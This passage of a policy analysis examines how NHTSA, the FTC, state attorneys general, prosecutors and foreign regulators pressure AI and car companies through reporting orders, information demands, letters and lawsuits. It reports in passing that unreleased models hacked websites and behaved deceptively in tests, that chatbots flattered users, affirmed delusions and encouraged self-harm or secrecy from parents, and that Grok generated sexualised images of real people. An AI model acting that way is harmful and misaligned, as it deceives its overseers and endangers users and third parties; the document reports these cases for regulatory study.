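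The order now burdens large Level 2 carmakers more than robotaxi operators, because the carmakers have to learn about crashes in cars that belong to customers. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and records nearly everything they do.

### Whether the 2025 changes favoured Tesla

In December 2024 Reuters reported that President-elect Trump's transition team had recommended abolishing the reporting order. Tesla disliked the order, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had been one of Trump's largest campaign donors and was about to become an adviser. When NHTSA loosened the order the following April, critics saw the change as a favour to Tesla, which filed most of the Level 2 reports. They pointed to the exemption for towed vehicles, which applies to Level 2 cars such as Tesla's but not to robotaxis such as Waymo's.

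The timing makes the suspicion reasonable, but the changes give it only limited support. NHTSA rejected abolishing the order, the option that would have helped Tesla most. The exemption covers every Level 2 carmaker, and robotaxi companies gained from the longer deadline and the $1,000 threshold. Tesla's cars mainly alert the company when an airbag fires, and it must still report those crashes, so the exemption may have removed fewer of Tesla's reports than the critics expected. NHTSA has kept the reports from 2021 to 2025 in a public archive, so anyone could measure which companies gained most by counting how many of each company's Level 2 reports were required only because a vehicle was towed.

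Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that NHTSA had cut reporting requirements when the real problem was that many companies "drastically underreported crashes". Because of the exemption, a drop in Level 2 reports after June 2025 could mean that cars are safer or just that fewer crashes have to be reported.

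### Penalties for poor reporting

NHTSA's main enforcement case concerned Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged them about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging.

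In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, follow a plan for correcting its reporting, and accept closer supervision for at least two years. Two months later it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a criminal fine of $500,000. The civil penalty was about 1% of the maximum set in the 2023 order. Cruise lost far more in other ways. California suspended its permit to run driverless cars within weeks of the crash, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

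The order partly worked, because it gave NHTSA a dated statement to compare with the evidence. But a company is easier to penalize for a false report than for a missing one. Cruise knew about the dragging and left it out of its report, while Ford didn't know that its cars had killed anyone. Under the current definition of notice, a company that collects less information about its cars runs less risk of a penalty.

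In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened, although the agency's crash-reporting order gave it one to five days. Tesla told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault. NHTSA set out to check whether Tesla was now reporting on time and whether older crashes were still missing from the database.

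## Federal Trade Commission information demands to AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the FTC has used both of its main compulsory tools, the 6(b) order and the civil investigative demand, on AI companies. It asks its questions in large single batches and publishes little of what the companies send back. NHTSA's order, by contrast, requires crash reports for as long as it is in force, and the agency publishes them every month.

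### Studies and investigations

The FTC uses civil investigative demands to investigate possible violations, not to study industries, and it needs little evidence to send one. *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, which Andrew Ferguson wrote as FTC chair in July 2025, sets out the rules. The Commission must have reason to believe that the recipient holds documents or information relevant to a violation. The recipient need not be a suspect, and it can be a non-profit that the FTC may have no power to sue. The FTC can require documents, written answers or testimony, but it must state what conduct it is investigating and which law applies.

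A 6(b) order carries daily fines for noncompliance, but the FTC has to ask a court to enforce a civil investigative demand, as the law firm BCLP points out. Most recipients still have good reason to cooperate, because the FTC also decides whether to sue.

A 6(b) study can lead to an enforcement case. If a company tells parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, but its answers to a 6(b) order include test results that suggest otherwise, the Commission can open an investigation of that company and demand the rest of the evidence. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) told chatbot makers that the FTC's study of their industry was laying the groundwork for possible new policy or enforcement, citing a statement by Commissioner Mark Meador. Companies therefore have good reason to have lawyers check their answers to a study almost as carefully as they would if they were under investigation.

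### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

In July 2023, eight months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the FTC sent the company a civil investigative demand. Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) reports that the public learned of the demand from The Washington Post. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had handled personal data unfairly or deceptively, and whether it had deceived consumers about risks of harm, including harm to people's reputations, which chatbots can cause by inventing damaging claims about them.

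The FTC's demand to OpenAI was 20 pages long, according to Benesch's *New FTC Investigation Into OpenAI* (2023). It covered how OpenAI trained its models, assessed their risks and monitored their use. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit was struck by how much of it concerned advertising. The FTC asked for every advertisement or public statement about the accuracy and abilities of OpenAI's products, and for any research into whether consumers understood them. This emphasis makes sense because the FTC doesn't approve AI models before release, but it already enforces a law that companies break when they exaggerate a product's accuracy.

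By early December 2026, more than three years later, no complaint, settlement or closing statement had become public. The FTC may have dropped the matter or continued it quietly. Its investigations are normally confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI satisfied the staff or the staff lost interest.

The leak let other AI companies see what worried the agency, so a private demand also worked as a public warning. The FTC doesn't fully control when a private demand becomes public. Its Office of Inspector General examined leaks to the press and concluded that some of the published information could only have come from inside the FTC, but did not identify anyone responsible (FTC OIG, 2026).

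### The study of AI investments

On 25 January 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. By the FTC technology staff's count, the first three, all cloud providers, had invested more than $20 billion in the other two. Each cloud provider was also developing its own AI models. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the study would show whether such deals risked distorting innovation and undermining fair competition.

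Press coverage blurred the difference between a study and a case. O'Brien (2024) reported in *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership* that antitrust enforcers were "opening an investigation" into the companies' relationships. Readers could easily have thought the FTC suspected the five companies of breaking the law.

The FTC published its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, on 17 January 2025. According to Khan, it showed how the partnerships could tie AI developers to one cloud provider, keep start-ups from getting what they need to build AI, and reveal sensitive information. The report states in its first pages that the staff had not assessed whether anyone had acted illegally.

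Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, supported parts of the report and opposed others in a statement that Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* was harsher. It said the FTC had found nothing disturbing, and compared Khan to a prosecutor whose indictments make the front page while the acquittals go unnoticed. The comparison is unfair to the staff, who had not charged anyone and were not trying to prove a violation. But launching a study can put companies under suspicion for a year, and a report with no view on legality does little to clear them.

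### The companion chatbot study

On 11 September 2025 the Commission voted 3–0 to send 6(b) orders about chatbots and young people to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, and gave them 45 days to answer. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) reports that parents were already suing some AI companies over their teenagers' suicides. Holyoak had urged the Commission to do such a study, and referred to signs that employees had warned their companies about releasing chatbots without enough protection for young users.

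The FTC asked how each company:

- makes money from the time and attention of its users
- processes what users type and produces the chatbot's replies
- develops and approves the characters that users talk to
- tests for harm, both before release and afterwards
- reduces harm, especially to children
- informs users and parents about the chatbot's features, intended audience, risks and use of data
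- enforces its own rules, such as age limits
- uses or shares personal information from conversations

It also wanted to know how the companies comply with the federal rule on children's online privacy.

These questions cover more than the advertising claims that interested the FTC in 2023. The answers about money, for example, could show whether a company rewards staff for keeping teenagers talking longer. Only the FTC would see those answers in full, unless it published a report.

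At about the same time, Meta stopped its AI tools from discussing subjects such as self-harm with teenagers, OpenAI was preparing parental controls, and Character Technologies promised more work with safety experts, according to eWeek's *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure*. The FTC can't be given much credit for these steps, because the companies were also facing lawsuits and bad publicity.

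By early December 2026, 450 days after the orders, the FTC had published no report from the study and announced no case based on it.

### The 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Maria Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each was more than 50 pages long, compared with 20 pages for the 2023 demand to OpenAI. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to make senior executives testify. The demands followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

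The FTC opened the investigation that summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It sent the information demands two weeks later.

Consumer protection law does not fit these incidents well, because the owner of a hacked website is usually not the AI company's customer. The request for marketing material suggests one way around this. If a company told customers that its safeguards worked and its own records show that they did not, the FTC could argue that the company deceived its customers, even if the hack harmed someone else.

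The 2026 demands overlap with two of the earlier inquiries that involved OpenAI. The FTC asked about privacy and advertising in 2023 and about safety testing in 2025. No public evidence shows that staff used the earlier answers to write the new questions, though it would be strange if they ignored them. Anthropic was not part of the 2025 chatbot study, so the orders issued for that study can't fully explain the investigation.

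Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), citing CBS, reports that the FTC also plans to seek information from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The FTC can do this even if METR has done nothing wrong, because the law lets it question anyone likely to hold relevant information. METR depends on the trust of AI companies, which may show outside evaluators less if they expect the FTC to obtain what they share.

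### From order to published findings

These inquiries can take years. The FTC sent the orders for its earlier study of social media and video services in December 2020 and published its report on 19 September 2024.

| Subject | Tool | Sent | Findings published | Time from order to findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and video services | 6(b) orders | December 2020 | 19 September 2024 | 45 months |
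| OpenAI | Civil investigative demand | July 2023 | None by early December 2026 | More than 40 months so far |
| AI investments | 6(b) orders | 25 January 2024 | 17 January 2025 | 358 days |
| Companion chatbots | 6(b) orders | 11 September 2025 | None by early December 2026 | 450 days so far |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Civil investigative demands | 14 October 2026 | None by early December 2026 | Less than two months so far |

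The FTC can send information demands quickly and start learning from them within weeks, but the public waits much longer for the findings. Even the study of AI investments took almost a year, and the social media study took as long as a contested rulemaking can. The FTC sent the social media orders before ChatGPT existed and published the resulting report more than a year after its first demand to OpenAI.

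The coming change of administration may partly explain the faster study's speed. The FTC released it three days before President Trump's second inauguration, when Khan was about to lose the chair. An unfinished report would have passed to successors who disagreed with parts of it. Two completed studies are too few to establish what normally determines how long a study takes, but the chatbot study has had no comparable deadline.

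Judging by time to publication is harsher on investigations than on studies, because an investigation that ends without a case produces no report, and publishing the evidence partway through could damage an innocent company. Delay is harder to excuse in a study, which has no suspect to protect, although the staff still have to remove trade secrets before publishing.

NHTSA also took almost a year to publish its first crash summaries, but it has kept the data current with monthly updates since then. A 6(b) study describes an industry at one point in time, and companies may have replaced the products it covers by the time the FTC publishes it.

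### Who receives an order

Paperwork requirements that start at ten recipients give the FTC a strong reason to keep its studies small, but they don't fully explain the recipient list for the chatbot study. The FTC could have added two more recipients without reaching ten, or three if it had sent a single order to Instagram and Meta.

The list omits the makers of some of the best-known companion apps, including Replika, Nomi, Chai and Talkie, which are sold mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to. Of the seven recipients, only Character Technologies had built its main business on such an app. The others were large technology companies or makers of general-purpose chatbots that people also use for company.

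The choice is defensible as a way to cover as many children as possible, since Instagram and Snapchat have far more young users than any specialist companion app. It is less suited to finding the worst practices, because small companies are less likely to employ people to test their products for harm to children. The FTC could question such companies regardless of the threshold by using civil investigative demands, which are exempt. An advertising inquiry it began in 2025 had 17 of these demands outstanding that July. But civil investigative demands require a possible violation to investigate, so the FTC would have to treat the small companies as part of an enforcement matter to learn what they do.

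### What an answer costs

There is no official estimate of what the AI companies spent on answering the FTC's demands. An agency has to estimate the burden when it seeks paperwork clearance, as NHTSA did for crash reports, but the FTC didn't need clearance for the seven orders in its chatbot study. Its announcement of the study gave no figure for hours or money.

The closest evidence comes from NewsGuard, a company outside the AI industry that rates the reliability of news sites and received one of the demands in the FTC's advertising inquiry. It handed over more than 41,000 pages and attended at least ten working sessions, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025), and FTC staff still wanted more.

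Large companies and start-ups have the same 45 days to respond. A large company will usually spend more in total, because it has more documents and more employees whose email might be relevant, but it also has lawyers on staff and software for searching its records. At a start-up, the people who must explain how the model was tested are often the people building the next one.

The legal test for an excessive demand should in principle favour small companies. A demand is unduly burdensome only if answering it would seriously disrupt the recipient's normal operations, and the same questions will disrupt a company of 20 people more than one of 20,000. In practice the FTC wants proof, preferably in sworn statements, which a small company may have to pay lawyers to prepare. In 1998 it rejected a small company's argument that it could not spare the staff and money, because the company had offered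 no evidence. In 2022 it rejected another recipient's complaint that a three-year demand covered nearly its whole existence and would take months to answer.

Recipients get more relief from negotiating a demand than from formally challenging it. FTC rules require them to discuss the demand with staff before petitioning the Commission, and staff can narrow the questions or extend the deadline. Negotiation favours companies that can hire lawyers who know what staff are likely to accept.

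### Media Matters v. FTC

An information demand can harm its recipient whatever the answers are. In 2025 a court found that the FTC had probably used one to punish a critic, the left-leaning non-profit press monitor Media Matters. In November 2023, Media Matters had reported that major companies' advertisements were appearing beside antisemitic posts on Elon Musk's social network, X. After X sued over the report, the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri sent Media Matters investigative demands, which federal courts blocked as likely retaliation.

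The FTC sent its own demand to Media Matters on 20 May 2025. It covered twenty categories of material, including the group's budgets and its methods for evaluating news sources. Media Matters petitioned the Commission to cancel the demand and sued five days later. The Commission rejected the petition after 37 days, in the decision Ferguson wrote.

Ferguson argued that the demand had nothing to do with the group's opinions. It was one of 17 in an inquiry into whether advertisers and their agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising from certain publishers, on the pretext of protecting brands from misinformation. Other recipients included advertising agencies, trade associations and companies that rate websites. Ferguson also argued that the public interest in gathering evidence outweighed any privilege journalists might have, and that Media Matters had not shown that the material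 was for newsgathering.

The FTC also argued in court that Media Matters had sued too early. The recipient of a civil investigative demand normally has to wait until the agency asks a judge to enforce the demand before raising objections in court. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, described an order blocking a demand before that point as almost unheard of.

Judge Sparkle Sooknanan issued a preliminary injunction against the FTC's demand to Media Matters on 15 August 2025, 87 days after the demand. On 23 October, in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit refused by two votes to one to suspend the injunction. Judges Millett and Wilkins reasoned that the harm had already begun, because other groups had stopped working with Media Matters and its editors had avoided at least one story about the FTC. They also reasoned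 that if the group had to wait for an enforcement case before suing, the agency could suppress its speech indefinitely by never bringing a case.

The judges also found enough evidence of a retaliatory motive to keep the block in place for now. The FTC had left out the legally required explanation of the suspected violation and added one only seven weeks later, after Media Matters had sued. Many of its questions concerned editorial work. Before becoming chair, Ferguson had promised to stand up to "the radical left" and to investigate advertiser boycotts, and he then hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters. The FTC had not shown that its 16 other demands were equally broad.

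Judge Walker, dissenting, thought the FTC was very likely to win. In the statements at issue, Ferguson had spoken of illegal collusion and never mentioned Media Matters, and the article was 18 months old when the FTC sent its demand. Officials often say what they will investigate before they do so. Walker pointed out that Khan had criticised Facebook by name many times before she led the FTC, which went on to pursue the company in court.

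Walker's comparison holds for the promises, because few new chairs could investigate anything if their earlier views counted as proof of bad faith. But Khan had criticised Facebook's business conduct, while the FTC's questions to Media Matters extended to its journalism. The agency also weakened its case by not stating its purpose at the start. If it had done so and asked all 17 recipients similar questions, Media Matters would have had a much weaker argument.

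The D.C. Circuit never issued a final ruling on the FTC's demand to Media Matters. On 13 April 2026, the judges sharply questioned the FTC's lawyer (Dreid, 2026, *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe*). Three days later, the FTC withdrew the demand, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. It also withdrew its demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which had sued as well (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others*).

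Media Matters accused the FTC of trying to escape a defeat, but the two sides settled, and Media Matters dropped its lawsuit on 4 May. According to Media Matters (2026), the FTC agreed never to send it a similar demand and confirmed in writing that the group was not the target of any investigation. The FTC's explanation is plausible because its settlement with the agencies gave it some of what it wanted from the inquiry, but the hearing three days earlier makes Media Matters' explanation hard to dismiss.

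NewsGuard was still arguing before the D.C. Circuit in October 2026 about the harm the FTC had caused it, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. Judges Millett and Wilkins had presumed that the facts of the Media Matters case were unique, but in May 2026 a federal court found that another FTC investigation, of a transgender health non-profit, violated the First Amendment. The FTC sued the non-profit the next month, according to Techdirt, a technology blog that is fiercely critical of Ferguson.

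OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to use the same argument against the October 2026 demands. Ferguson's reported view is that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, which concerns their products, not their opinions. METR would be better placed if the FTC demanded its unpublished research, because it is a non-profit that mainly studies AI and publishes its findings. It would still need evidence that the agency was punishing it for something it had published.

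## Letters from attorneys general and foreign regulators to chatbot makers, 2025 and 2026

On 25 August 2025, 17 days before the FTC sent its orders about companion chatbots, 44 attorneys general sent a joint letter to a dozen AI companies about child safety. An attorney general is the chief legal officer of a state or territory and can sue companies on its behalf. A longer and more demanding letter followed that December. By mid-October 2026, nine states had sued OpenAI.

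### Why a joint letter carries weight

A joint letter has no more legal force than an FDA warning letter, and a company that ignores one has not broken any order. But every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and each attorney general who signs can sue under that law without waiting for the others. While an FDA letter comes from one agency, a company that receives a letter with 44 signatures could face 44 lawsuits, in different courts and under laws that differ in detail, and winning in one state would not guarantee winning in another.

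State suits can also cost a company more than federal ones. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, while many state laws set a fine for each violation. If a state allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and a judge counts each of 20,000 misled children as one violation, the maximum fine in that state alone would be $200 million. Judges seldom go that high, but a company's lawyers have to consider the figure when dozens of states want to settle at once.

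Meta's experience makes the threat of litigation credible. In 2023, 42 attorneys general joined litigation against the company (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In August 2026, Meta settled for $18 billion and agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial and resolving claims by nearly every state (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

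States can also write to as many companies as they like, because the Paperwork Reduction Act binds only federal agencies. Both 2025 letters had 13 addressees, counting Luka and its product Replika separately. The list also included Chai and Nomi, so the states reached three companion apps that the FTC left out of its study.

Signing a letter takes an attorney general little effort and creates no duty to investigate or sue, so officials who would not agree on a lawsuit can agree on a letter. The number of signatures is therefore a better guide to how widely officials share a concern than to how many will go to court.

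### The two letters of 2025

The August letter followed the disclosure of internal documents in which Meta permitted its chatbots to flirt and play romantic roles with children, including eight-year-olds, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025). Tennessee, Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina led the group, which demanded that companies adopt policies against sexualising children but set no deadline. The National Association of Attorneys General, which sent the letter, described it as a notice to the industry that proposed no specific enforcement.

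The attorneys general ended with a warning: "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The letter will make it hard for a recipient to argue later that it didn't know about the danger, as an FDA warning letter does.

In a second letter, dated 9 December, state attorneys general (2025) objected to "sycophantic and delusional outputs". A sycophantic chatbot flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of the truth. The attorneys general blamed this partly on training that uses people's ratings of a model's answers, which can teach the model to match users' beliefs. They listed deaths, poisonings and hospital stays for psychosis that press and medical reports had linked to chatbots.

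This time 42 signed, led by Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). They asked for meetings and gave the companies 38 days, until 16 January 2026, to commit to 16 changes. These included:

- testing models for such outputs before release, and recalling a product if the company can't stop them
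- showing a permanent warning on the screen where the user types
- separating decisions about safety from decisions about revenue
- submitting to outside audits that state and federal regulators could review
- letting independent researchers test systems before release and publish without the company's approval
- keeping a public log of incidents and notifying users who had seen harmful outputs

Some of these measures are ordinary product-safety steps, while others would open a company's development process to outsiders. The attorneys general cited general duties to warn users of risks, to avoid selling defective products, to deal honestly with consumers and to protect children's privacy online. None of these duties plainly requires a company to let academics test an unreleased model.

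The attorneys general also defined a delusional output broadly, as one that is false or likely to mislead, including any in which the chatbot passes for a person. The definition covers a wrong train time as well as a chatbot assuring a disturbed user that a delusion is real. A company could seriously promise to keep its chatbot from affirming delusions, but hardly to prevent every factual error.

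The attorneys general presented much more evidence about some recipients than others. Eight of their ten examples of disturbing conversations with children came from one campaign group's report on Character.AI, the companion app made by Character Technologies. Apple and Anthropic nevertheless received the same demands and deadline.

Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies announced or promised protections for teenagers around the time of the FTC's orders and within weeks of the August letter. The evidence that the letter prompted these protections is no stronger than the evidence that the orders did. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI the day after the letter. Meta had a reason to act before any official wrote to it, because its own rules had caused the scandal.

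The effect of the December letter should be easier to test, because the letter made specific demands and set a deadline. However, the attorneys general asked companies to reply by email to four state lawyers, so outsiders had no record of who had agreed to what. A researcher could still compare the products before and after 16 January on demands that anyone can check, such as the on-screen warning and the public log. Companies had few other reasons to start a public log of their chatbots' failures, so a new log would be better evidence that the letter worked than new parental controls, which parents' lawsuits and the FTC were also encouraging.

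### From letters to lawsuits

Florida, which had signed both letters, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, about four and a half months after the December letter's deadline. It was the first state to sue the company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026).

Much of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI concerns advertising. It contrasts the company's assurances that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers with allegations that the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and helped mass shooters. It also cites the claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was like having a team of PhD-level experts in one's pocket. Consumer protection law suits this kind of argument because a state can use it against a company that misdescribes its chatbot, even without a statute about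 chatbots. Florida relied only on state law and disclaimed any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

Florida also sued Altman personally. It asked for fines and an order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

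Eleven days later, on 12 June, New York served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of attorneys general. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) put the coalition at 42, the same number as had signed the December letter, though not necessarily the same states. The subpoena covered advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health data, and the treatment of children and older people. It also covered "model sycophancy", according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). The states had asked about sycophancy in December, when companies were free not to answer, but the subpoena required OpenAI to produce documents or persuade a court to narrow the demand.

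OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would cooperate. Days earlier, it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing at a valuation of $852 billion. A company preparing to sell shares has to tell investors about serious legal risks, so a subpoena can cost it money before anyone has proved wrongdoing.

In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The December letter had asked for chatbots to adjust to a user's age, but the product arrived seven months after the letter's deadline and two months after Florida's suit and the subpoena. The timing suggests that the suit and the subpoena did more than the letter to prompt the release, along with dozens of private lawsuits and, probably, the Meta settlement that August. Tests by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families,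 found that some of the protections did not work as intended.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. They also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. The states want fines, damages and changes to the product, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

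Signing the letters was a poor predictor of suing. Seven of the eight October plaintiffs had signed at least one letter. Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia had signed both, and Kansas neither. Of the eight states that led the two letters, only West Virginia sued. Of the 44 attorneys general who signed in August 2025, seven had sued OpenAI by mid-October 2026, counting Florida. Politics probably played a part, since all the October plaintiffs except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, while both letters were bipartisan. Other states may still be waiting for the documents they demanded in June.

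The suits also went well beyond the letters. Several states complained about AI agents that had hacked into other companies and deceived their users, and Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Some states asked the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. The attorneys general had mentioned none of this in 2025, so the letters gave OpenAI no warning on these points.

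OpenAI answered that it would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It has a point about consistency, since the states had sent the same 16 demands to 13 addressees, and Meta's conduct, not OpenAI's, had prompted the first letter. But the states say that ChatGPT has nearly half the American chatbot market, and an attorney general with a small staff has good reason to start with the most widely used product.

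The Associated Press noted that all the incidents in the suits may date from before August. If so, OpenAI can also argue that the states are asking judges to change a product it has already changed. The states replied that the new version isn't clearly safer. Fines for past conduct don't depend on whether the new version is safer.

### Character.AI

Character Technologies was one of the smaller companies the attorneys general wrote to. Its Character.AI service offers chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities and sometimes therapists or doctors. Several states began investigating the company after a 2024 lawsuit over the death by suicide of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. They found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

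In October 2025 the company announced that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. This was a bigger concession than any of the large companies had made, since these conversations were the main thing the service offered. The announcement came two months after the August letter and before the December one, but the company was also facing the FTC's orders, the state investigations and lawsuits by several families. Kentucky, which signed both letters, sued the company anyway in January 2026.

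By October 2026 Character Technologies was in bankruptcy proceedings and might sell its business. On 14 October, the same day as the eight suits against OpenAI, 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the bankruptcy court. They wanted any sale to include protections for children and for Character's records, which contain private conversations about users' mental health and relationships. They argued that the company's limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them.

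The company had made a change the states wanted, but no court order or settlement required a new owner to keep it, and a buyer might well want teenage users back. An informal tool can leave this gap even when it works. Meta's concessions took longer, but the states have a settlement they can enforce.

Bankruptcy also changes what the states can do, because a threat of fines has little effect on a company that can't pay its existing debts. The states can still object to a sale, and reserved the right to do so. In the notice, they described chatbots that had posed as adults and licensed professionals and encouraged children to hide conversations from their parents, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

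Private lawsuits and the loss of young users could each have seriously damaged Character Technologies, so it would be wrong to blame the letters for its bankruptcy. The case still suggests that the same pressure can affect companies very differently. OpenAI answered a subpoena, nine state lawsuits and dozens of private ones while preparing to list its shares, whereas Character Technologies gave up part of its main product and ended up in bankruptcy court.

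### The prosecutors' letter of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to AI companies asking them to stop people from using chatbots to plan shootings. Twenty-one prosecutors signed, including all five New York City district attorneys and the chief prosecutors in Denver and Seattle. The letters followed a mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas that came after conversations with chatbots, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). Recipients included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Character.AI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

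The prosecutors proposed five safeguards. Chatbots would refuse to give information that makes gun violence easier, such as how to buy a gun without a background check. If a user showed interest in firearms along with violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot would switch to a crisis mode that the user couldn't undo by calling the conversation role play. Staff would review high-risk conversations, and companies would refer serious threats to the police or a mental health team. Companies would also publish their firearms policies in one place and audit them.

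OpenAI already bans the use of ChatGPT for violence, but the prosecutors objected that its policies don't mention firearms by name and don't require the company to alert the police. They asked for meetings and announced no penalty. They have less leverage than the attorneys general because local prosecutors mostly bring criminal cases against individuals, and proving that a company committed a crime through its chatbot would be difficult.

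Their request also conflicts with another official demand. In October, 40 attorneys general worried about how much Character.AI knew about its users' private lives. Human review and referrals to the police require companies to look more closely at such conversations. A company could meet both demands by reviewing only the most alarming exchanges and deleting the rest quickly, but neither group of officials has told companies how to strike that balance.

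### Seven responses to Grok

In early January 2026, regulators in several countries responded to sexualised images of real people made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok to make the images from photographs, and it posted the results publicly on X. Most of the targets were women, and some were children.

India's information technology ministry acted first, writing to X on 2 January. It gave the company 72 hours to report what it had done and warned that X could lose its protection from liability for users' posts. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of the year so they would be available for an investigation. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines then blocked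 Grok. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, demanding that it stop conduct he considered illegal.

| Regulator | Tool | Date | Deadline | Result by early February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Letter demanding a report | 2 January | 72 hours, later extended to 7 January | X removed posts and accounts |
| Ofcom | Request for an explanation | 5 January | 9 January | X replied; formal investigation from 12 January |
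| European Commission | Order to keep documents | 8 January | Until the end of 2026 | Formal investigation from 26 January |
| Indonesia | Block | 10 January | None | Lifted with conditions on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Block, after two notices to the companies | 11 January | None | Lifted on 23 January |
| Philippines | Block | Mid-January | None | Lifted within about a week |
| California | Cease-and-desist letter | 16 January | Five days | State investigation continued |

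On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which critics thought turned the abuse into a paid feature. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid.

California's letter came two days after the second change and the Commission's formal investigation came 12 days after it, so neither prompted it. Bonta's announcement of an investigation on 14 January may have added to the pressure. The first change fell on Ofcom's deadline, and the second came within four days of the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks.

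These dates don't show which regulator persuaded X. The company made its main changes worldwide while several governments were pressing it and advertisers, journalists and victims were complaining. If X had restricted Grok only in Britain, or only in Indonesia, a researcher could credit that country's regulator with much more confidence.

The comparison is better evidence of how regulators choose their tools, since each used a power it already had. Ofcom and the Commission can fine a company a percentage of its worldwide revenue, but only after an investigation, so they began by asking questions and preserving evidence. Indonesia and Malaysia could order internet providers to cut off access and did so within days. Blocking also gave them leverage. Malaysia, which was not satisfied with the response to its two earlier notices, restored access after the companies promised safeguards. The block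 also cut off Grok for Malaysians who had no interest in such images.

American states had no tool as quick as blocking a chatbot. In addition to California's letter, a bipartisan group of attorneys general demanded that xAI stop Grok from generating child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Illinois Attorney General. The attorneys general would have had to go to court to force xAI to comply.

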